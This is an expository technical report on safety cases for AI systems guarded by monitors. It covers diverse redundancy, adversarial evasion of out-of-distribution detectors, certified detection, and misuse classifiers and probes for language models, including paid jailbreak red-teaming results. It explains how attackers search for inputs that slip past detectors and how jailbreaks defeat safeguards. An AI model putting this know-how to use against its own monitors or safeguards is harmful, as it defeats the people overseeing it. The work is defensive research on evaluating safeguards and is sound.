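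The bound holds once the two aleatory probabilities are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the engineering problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, A fails on 0.02% of demands and B has a 2% chance of being imperfect. If it is hard, the figures are 0.18% and 18%. The averages are 0.1% and 10%, and their product is 0.01%. The average of the two products is 0.0164%, which is 64% higher. The difference is again a covariance, this time between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can still obtain a conservative bound by estimating three numbers.

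Testing cannot easily support a claim of perfection, because a long run without failures is also what one would expect from a channel that fails extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below a small number ε. If q is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

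P(system fails) ≤ ε · (1 − q) + pA · q

The extra term covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε should be about 0.0001. If pA is 0.001 and q is 5%, the system fails on at most 0.0145% of demands, compared with 0.005% if the 5% were the chance that B is not perfect. The bound improves on pA only if ε is smaller than pA. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that showing a rate of 0.0001 with 99% confidence by testing alone takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

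A learned detector rarely qualifies for either version. If testers have seen it miss a dangerous input, its probability of imperfection is 1, so the first bound gives no credit for the monitor. Quasi-perfection would require a very low miss rate on inputs that nobody has collected, and no detector can guarantee that in general. Engineers also have no precise specification of "unfamiliar" against which to prove the detector correct.

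A rule on measured variables has a better chance. For the factory robot, an engineer can prove that the program applies the braking-distance rule correctly and test the laser separately. But the rule must cover the hazard in the safety case. A monitor could perfectly enforce the runway model's landing cone without preventing any of the model's errors inside it. A simple monitor can also be inadequate. The LiDAR monitor contained no machine learning and prevented only 54% to 76% of crashes. Because a monitor that rejects every input would be perfect by this definition, unnecessary shutdowns need a separate analysis.

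### Testing and arguing for diversity

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini distinguish between diversity in how teams work, in the products they build and in how those products fail. Using different teams and training sets gives some reason to expect different failures, but only testing the model and its monitor on the same inputs shows whether their failures differ.

The 2021 safety-case templates include an example of two object detectors that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. The example claim is that both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time, which is 0.15 × 0.15 and holds if the misses are independent. The templates call for test results to support that independence. If both detectors missed the same 22 vehicles out of 1,000, the result would be consistent with independence, but the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. A safety case can use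 that upper limit directly, without claiming independence.

Testing the monitor only on the model's errors doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed. Suppose the model errs on 1% of inputs and the safety case allows a joint failure on 1 input in 10,000. To support that limit, developers could test 30,000 independent inputs and find no joint failures, or they could collect 300 of the model's errors and show that the monitor catches them all. Finding those 300 errors would also take about 30,000 inputs. Inserting artificial faults would produce errors faster, but the monitor may catch these errors more or less often than the model's real ones.

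Developers also need to look for causes of joint failure that the test inputs may not include. In a common-cause analysis, they trace what the model and monitor share, such as a data stream, a GPS signal, a computer or a situation that is difficult for both. The templates list these as "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold, and the safety case has to answer each one. Possible answers include giving the monitor a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. If some dependence remains, developers can justify a level of dependence and include it in the risk calculation. The monitors in the templates' main example don't use machine learning, because it could make the monitors' behaviour impossible to verify.

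A single shared cause of failure can cancel much of the benefit of redundancy. In the templates' example, five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, and a majority vote detects 99.1%. Suppose instead that 5% of objects are of a type missing from all the training data, so every sensor misses them. If each sensor still detects 90% overall and the sensors fail independently on the other objects, the majority vote detects only 94.9%. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not raise that figure above 95%.

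According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart to encourage diversity would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but their airworthiness certification did not rely on it, so the diversity added an extra margin of safety.

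## Inputs chosen to evade the detector

The fourth premise of the argument for a monitored model is that nobody chooses inputs to evade the detector. If someone does, a miss rate measured on ordinary data can no longer be used as a probability of harm. An attacker will look for an input that the detector accepts and the model gets wrong, and can keep trying until one works.

### A 1% miss rate under chance and under search

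Suppose a detector misses 1% of unfamiliar inputs. If a system receives ten unfamiliar inputs a day by chance, the detector lets one through about every ten days. If the model errs on 30% of those, it makes about one such error a month.

Suppose someone submits unfamiliar inputs on purpose, each drawn independently from the same pool. The chance that at least one of n inputs gets past the detector is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. At one try a second, the detector's first miss takes 100 seconds on average, and the first miss that the model also gets wrong takes about five and a half minutes. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the average time to the first miss to just under three hours.

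An attacker who can see the detector's scores can find an input that evades it faster than by random guessing if they keep changing whichever input came closest. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search in private and send the operator only inputs that evade it, so the detector's miss rate on those inputs is 100%.

The ordinary miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, weighted by how often each input occurs. An attacker can evade the detector if it accepts even one of the unfamiliar inputs the attacker can produce. Tests on a sample estimate the miss rate but reveal little about whether such an input exists. The *GradPCA* theorem also matters more under attack, because an attacker has a reason to look for the distribution on which a detector does no better than guessing.

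An operator can lock an account after a set number of tries. With a limit of five, an attacker who guesses at random has a 4.9% chance of success per account, though using 100 accounts would raise it to 99%. Other defences check for series of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to get around such defences succeeded against its method only by adding a lot of visible noise to the pictures. This helps if the attacker needs the picture to look normal, but not against an attacker who searches on a private copy and sends a single query.

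### Detectors tested by people who knew their design

Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Researchers limit the size of the change to a distance ε. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another, written ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between two pictures treated as lists of numbers.

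Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors of adversarial examples against attackers who did not know a detector was there, attackers who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and attackers who knew both. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits from attackers who were unaware of it. It caught none from fully informed attackers, who needed changes only about 10% larger than without the detector. Fully informed attackers evaded all ten detectors, and keeping the parameters secret did not prevent evasion.

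The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures for which the network's answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered digits. Their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was much stronger than it was, so a failed attack may show only that the attack was poor.

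Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar pictures to make them look familiar to detectors for CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. With changes of at most 2/255, a detector based on the classifier's top probability missed 93% of the unfamiliar pictures, and at 8/255 it missed 99.99%. The best standard detector they tested missed 79% at 2/255 and 99.6% at 8/255.

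The paper's own method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each picture. It takes the median score and raises it if the picture already looks familiar and the scores vary little. The best version missed 51% of unfamiliar pictures at an attack strength of 2/255 and 82% at 8/255. Adding more noise protects better against large changes but makes the detector worse on unaltered pictures, as the table shows for a version of ROSS built on another score, GEN.

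| Noise level | Miss rate, unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32% | 66% | 85% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 53% | 71% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 59% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 83% | 84% | 84% |

At the highest noise level, attacks barely change the miss rate because the detector already misses most unaltered pictures. The figures measured under attack are only lower limits on the worst case. Most of the attacks targeted the underlying score instead of the whole of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues ran a small test of attacks aimed at ROSS itself and found them weaker, but a better attack might do more damage.

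### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Many researchers expected it to be easier to detect an altered picture than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject. It is robust at distance ε on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

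1. The classifier receives a picture z, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original x.
2. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label. This label is correct because z is within ε of x.
3. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close and the detector accepts it.
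4. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector accepts it, so its label must be correct.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

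The search in step 3 is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so the result does not provide a practical classifier. It is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that classifier robustness is limited more by lack of data than by lack of computing power. A detector with very strong results therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, and if its developers claim no such breakthrough, their tests were probably too weak.

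Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to resist changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often just replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several.

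The check has limits. Somebody may find a way to turn more computing power into robustness, which would make a strong detector less surprising. The proof also works only for measures of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property. Finally, the theorem concerns altered versions of familiar pictures, so it places no such limit on a detector that only has to keep rejecting altered pictures of unfamiliar things.

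### Certified detectors

A certificate is a mathematical limit that holds for every change within a stated size, including changes that no tester has tried. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives such limits for a classifier's confidence around unfamiliar pictures. Its method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values possible at each layer of the network. If one unit computes 2a − b, and small changes to the picture can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the unit's output cannot exceed 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 or fall below 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence. This limit may be higher than the true maximum, because the extreme values may never occur together.

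Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep their confidence provably low on a large collection of outside pictures, even when those pictures are slightly altered. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, they could guarantee a confidence below 22.7% as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

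To summarise results over many pictures, they computed a guaranteed AUROC, which replaces the actual confidence for each unfamiliar picture with its upper limit. A network trained on house numbers reached a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs, for changes of up to 0.03, with no loss of accuracy on the house numbers. Results were much weaker when CIFAR-10 was the familiar collection and the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. Full training gave a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%, but lowered the ordinary AUROC to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for a normally trained network.

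Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided most of this cost by adding a small certified network, the discriminator, to an ordinary classifier. The discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is familiar, and the system mixes the classifier's answer with an even spread over all K classes in that proportion. If q is the highest value the discriminator can give to any altered version of a picture, then:

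confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q

With ten classes and q = 0.2, confidence can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, however badly the attacker has misled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the combined system classified 94.99% of familiar pictures correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

The guarantee is much less useful at a fixed threshold. The next table gives miss rates for a system trained on nine kinds of animal. The thresholds accept 95% of familiar pictures, and each pixel can be changed by up to 0.01.

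| Unfamiliar pictures | Combined system: unaltered | Combined system: guaranteed limit | Discriminator alone: unaltered | Discriminator alone: guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 18.5% | 100% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| Aircraft | 0.5% | 100% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| Cars | 0.0% | 100% | 51.7% | 63.7% |

The combined system detects unaltered pictures of cars perfectly but guarantees nothing about altered ones. In Meinke and colleagues' tests, attacks got essentially all of the altered pictures past it, even though its guaranteed AUROC for cars was 65.7%. The discriminator alone has a meaningful guarantee but misses more than half of the unaltered pictures.

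Even a certified miss rate is an average over starting pictures. The discriminator's limit of 65.2% means that 34.8% of the flower pictures are safe from every small change, but an attacker can start from one of the others. Meinke and colleagues chose not to report the worst case over all starting pictures because a single confident mistake would bring that score close to zero.

Certificates have since become available for more kinds of detector. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection for any network architecture, without extra training, for changes within an ℓ2 distance. For altered versions of familiar pictures, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that its detector rejects every adversarial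 example within a stated ℓ2 distance, though it also raises some false alarms on unaltered inputs. An earlier method guarantees that every input it flags is adversarial, but it may miss others.

The value of a certificate therefore depends on which error it covers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning during use. A simulated attack moved the features of unfamiliar inputs three quarters of the way towards those of familiar inputs. The average false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, which is consistent with the certificate, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. A safety case that cited only the certificate would not reveal this drop in detection.

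### Claims that an evaluation can support

A developer can claim a bound on how many inputs evade the detector for a stated set of changes. The discriminator's results support the claim that at most 65.2% of flower pictures like those tested can get past the detector when each pixel changes by no more than 0.01. Whether this is useful depends on what attackers can do. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, which the bound does not cover. An attacker who uploads files to a website may not need to keep the changes small.

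A developer can also claim that the detector withstands a stated amount of effort by attackers. Suppose ten teams each get full details of the detector and two weeks to evade it, and all fail. If they are a fair sample of likely attackers, the calculation used for clean test results gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26% on the chance that another such team would succeed, at 95% confidence. Thirty failed teams would lower the limit to 9.5%. The developer also has to estimate how many teams will attack. If 50 try independently and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. The claim no longer holds once attackers find better methods.

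For either claim, testers should count the cases included in the hazard sum, where the model errs and the detector accepts the input. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calls this joint success and reports it for attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together. *GraphRectify* (2026) also ends its evaluation with such attacks. Testing on unfamiliar inputs has often been narrower. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over five attacks and a test without an attack, and notes that the earlier studies it cites used only one type of attack.

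Some published claims of robustness have failed when a second team tested them. Meinke and colleagues retested published models for two earlier detection methods, ATOM and ACET. The paper that introduced ATOM had reported near-perfect results on these models for input changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03). With changes of 0.01, three of the four models had almost no robustness. A safety case should therefore rely on attacks by people who did not build the detector and who gain from breaking it.

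### Systems that face no adversary

Many systems don't need any of these claims. Fog and snow don't change in response to a detector, and a camera in a closed factory may never receive an input chosen to evade one. For such systems, the hazard sum can still use a miss rate measured on a representative sample, subject to the earlier doubts about unforeseen inputs. SMIRK's safety case excludes deliberate attacks, which is reasonable for a simulated country road.

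Requiring these systems to withstand attacks could make them less safe. In the first table above, increasing the noise level from 0.025 to 0.25 lowers the miss rate under the strongest attack from 96% to 84%, but raises the miss rate on unaltered pictures from 32% to 82%. A developer whose system will never face an attack should choose the lower noise level.

The developer still has to give evidence that nobody is choosing the inputs. The safety case should record who can supply them, what those people could gain from a wrong answer and whether they find out when the detector rejects something. An honest user can also select inputs by retrying. If an insurer's website rejects a customer's photograph, the customer may keep taking pictures until one is accepted. With a 1% miss rate, five unsuitable photographs have a 4.9% chance of including one that the system accepts. The developer of a language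 model open to the public can expect deliberate attempts at evasion, and in some safety arguments the model itself is a possible source of them.

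## Detectors of misuse in language models

Because anyone can send requests to a public language model, developers run detectors alongside it to catch requests for help with things like cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Unlike a sign reader, which does harm when it misreads a sign, a language model does harm when it correctly answers a request for help with a weapon. Knowing which inputs the model gets right therefore doesn't show which requests are safe to answer.

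### The envelope of a general-purpose model

SMIRK's developers could specify a top speed, a type of road and the weather, but a chatbot's users may ask about anything. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks without an operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf's proposed ODD describes the application, the people involved, the system's interfaces, the social groups it could harm and the assets it could expose. Developers would then assess each application separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle. This could work for a model that only summarises hospital notes, but a public chatbot's ODD would have to include nearly everything or exclude most of what people use it for.

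*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for agents, which are language models that act through software tools or robots. The ODD covers the physical surroundings, the state of the sensors, the context (such as time of day), the rules on who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. Within the ODD, a separate "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because the room is closed for a clinical procedure, but lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed because the corridor is still within the ODD. Bensalem and colleagues note that out-of-distribution detection doesn't show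 whether a system is inside its ODD.

A developer can enforce a list of permitted tools exactly, just as it can enforce the fixed ranges of a box-shaped envelope. Such a list does little to prevent misuse of a chatbot whose only permitted action is writing text, since that text could be lecture notes or instructions for a weapon. In practice, developers describe the forbidden content in words, and a detector must judge whether a request or an answer fits the description.

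### Why novelty is a poor sign of harm

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a novelty detector rejects the most unusual 1%. Of the 1,000 requests it rejects in every 100,000, on average at most one is harmful. The rest come from people who write in a rare dialect, paste in odd file formats or work in a small field. If harmful requests are no more unusual than others, the detector also misses 99% of them.

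Many harmful requests look ordinary. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests from people who defend computers, and somewhat resemble everyday coding questions. Their harmless test prompts include questions about how a well-known data breach happened and requests to check code for weaknesses. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data covers all of these subjects, so neither the harmful nor the harmless requests are far from that data. However, some attempts at evasion look strange, so novelty has a little value as one signal among several.

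### What the detectors read and learn from

Developers therefore train detectors on examples of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. The team writes a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind. Software translates and rephrases them and adds simulated attacks, and contractors supply more harmless text. The team then trains a language model to tell permitted content from restricted content. When the threat changes, the team can edit the constitution and generate new data.

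A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

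| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | Synthetic requests based on the constitution | Before the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | Synthetic answers based on the constitution | After any token |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | The same kinds of synthetic data | Before or during the answer |
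| Anthropic's probe | Claude's activations during the exchange | About a quarter of the exchange data | During the answer |
| Google DeepMind's probe | Gemini's activations on the request | Cyberattack requests labelled by experts, and harmless traffic | Before the answer |
| Prompted language model | The request, with written instructions | No special training | Before the answer |

### Anthropic's tests with paid attackers

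Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a fault in the software around the classifier, which shows that testers need to attack the whole system. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it.

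A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of attempted jailbreaks that included kinds absent from its training, while the model on its own blocked 14%. However, these jailbreaks were a fixed set generated by software. The paid attackers had faced the earlier version, which withstood them but was unusable.

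Cunningham and colleagues again used people to test newer designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column of the table shows how much computation the safeguards use relative to the first system.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
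|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the last system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and the final score combines the two. On a fixed set of attacks, the scores of the probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, so the probe and classifier are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

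The cost saving is very large, but the security gain is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

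### Probes for Gemini and longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, and probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage hardly changes the average for a very long input. The probe they selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The next table compares several detectors on long prompts, which the team made by combining requests with large collections of code.

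| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

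Taking the highest value over a long text also gives a harmless prompt many chances to score high, which probably explains the 13.6%. Training on long prompts worked as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much, missed 14% and 21%. When Flash judged the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has deployed probes based on this work. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

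### Tests on datasets the detector has never seen

Published detectors of malicious prompts often reach an AUROC above 0.99. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that much of this performance depends on how researchers divide the data. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of four open models. With the usual method, which splits every dataset between training and test data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the score fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

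Most of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe that detects a prompt's source can often predict its label. Another classifier, trained to identify the source dataset from the model's internal features, was right 96.6% of the time. But the drop was also large on datasets containing both kinds of prompt, and removing the 14 most suspicious features from one probe barely changed its score. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

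Results varied widely around the average. The Llama probe detected 99% of the prompts in one held-out set of attacks on agents, while a probe on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, detected none of them. The Llama probe detected only 43% of HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On a collection of harmless office emails, it raised false alarms on about 0.8% when its training data included other emails from the collection, and on 17.4% when it did not. Fomin also tried a method based on Mahalanobis distance instead of a trained classifier, which was 5.8 points less accurate.

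*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also tests on datasets kept out of training, but those datasets provide only 376 malicious prompts. Even if a detector caught all 376, its miss rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence.

### One harmful request in 100,000

Test sets also contain far more harm than real traffic does. Almost half of Fomin's prompts are malicious. Suppose that in use one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A million requests then give these results:

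- Ten requests are harmful, and the detector flags nine of them.
- The other 999,990 are harmless, and the detector flags about 1,000 of them.
- The share of flags that are real is 9 / (9 + 1,000), or about 0.9%.

For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. A second check can also raise the share of real flags. If it confirms 90% of the real flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the others, about eight real flags and ten false ones remain, so about 45% are real. However, the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful requests. This calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's.

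Anthropic's last system refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If ten of those million requests were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be justified. Whether this matters depends on what follows a flag, since a needless refusal wastes some of a user's time but a needless report to the police could be serious. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, this weighting makes one missed attack count as much as 10,000 false alarms.

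Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but how much stronger depends on whether a user's false alarms are independent. If they are, and each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless user who sends 20 requests has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more flags. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests will almost certainly get that many. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and sends only harmful requests, about 99% of the accounts with three or more flags belong to malicious users. In practice, false alarms are not independent. A security researcher may set off the detector every day, so a rule based on repeated flags would ban the people whose work most resembles an attack.

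### Classifiers on released models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that pass flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes flagged harmless requests. According to Fable 5's system card (a report on a model's tests and risks), the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers hand over so many of them. False alarms are less disruptive with this fallback than they would be if the system refused flagged requests, but the fallback is safe only if the weaker model can answer those requests safely.

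Anthropic soon tightened Fable 5's safeguards, then loosened some of them. A jailbreak led to US export controls, and by 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses other techniques. In August, Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

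Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is more capable in cybersecurity. In the September system card, it accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still intervene more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Fable 5.2, which followed in November.

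### A safety case based on effort

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. One argues that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm. The other accepts that it has the ability and relies on safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out the second kind for an imaginary developer. Their main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. The argument concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and proceeds as follows:

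1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps towards one kind of harm.
2. A paid red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) tries to get these requests answered. The developer records how many each member gets answered in a given time, and adds time for the account bans they would have suffered.
3. An "uplift model" converts this time into a yearly risk.
4. The red team keeps searching after release. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

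In the uplift model, the yearly risk is:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards make an attempt take longer. If an attacker needs r answers, sends Q requests a day and loses E(r) days evading the safeguards, the attempt takes r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q.

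Suppose people make five attempts at misuse a year. Each attempt needs 150 answers from the assistant, which takes 30 days at five answers a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 1% chance of success. Of the people who try, 40% would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 60. Without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the expected number falls to 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005. If 0.003 successes a year would be expected without the assistant, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 0.017 to 0.002.

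This case replaces four of the five premises of the argument for a monitored model and widens the fifth.

| Premise | In the misuse safety case |
|---|---|
| The model is safe inside its envelope | The model is dangerous without safeguards, but adds serious risk only through one stated route |
| The monitor has a known catch rate | Evading all the safeguards together takes a known amount of time |
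| The monitor's misses are not concentrated on the model's errors | Unnecessary, because the red team attacks the model and its detectors together |
| Nobody chooses inputs to evade the monitor | Attackers do, and the red team is at least as capable as they are |
| The fallback is safe and in use | The developer also bans accounts, repairs weaknesses daily and corrects the whole deployment within a month |

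### Objections to the effort argument

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. In the example above, if 20% of attackers rather than 10% would persist for 60 days, the assistant's contribution more than triples, from 0.002 to 0.007. Nobody can survey would-be attackers to find out which figure is right. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones would cause false alarms about harmless models.

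It is also unclear which measure of effort to use. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. If that person publishes the method, everyone else can use it almost at once. In the example, a shared universal jailbreak that cut the delay from 30 days to one would raise the risk almost to its level without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expect this, so their developer pays people to report jailbreaks and searches for them online.

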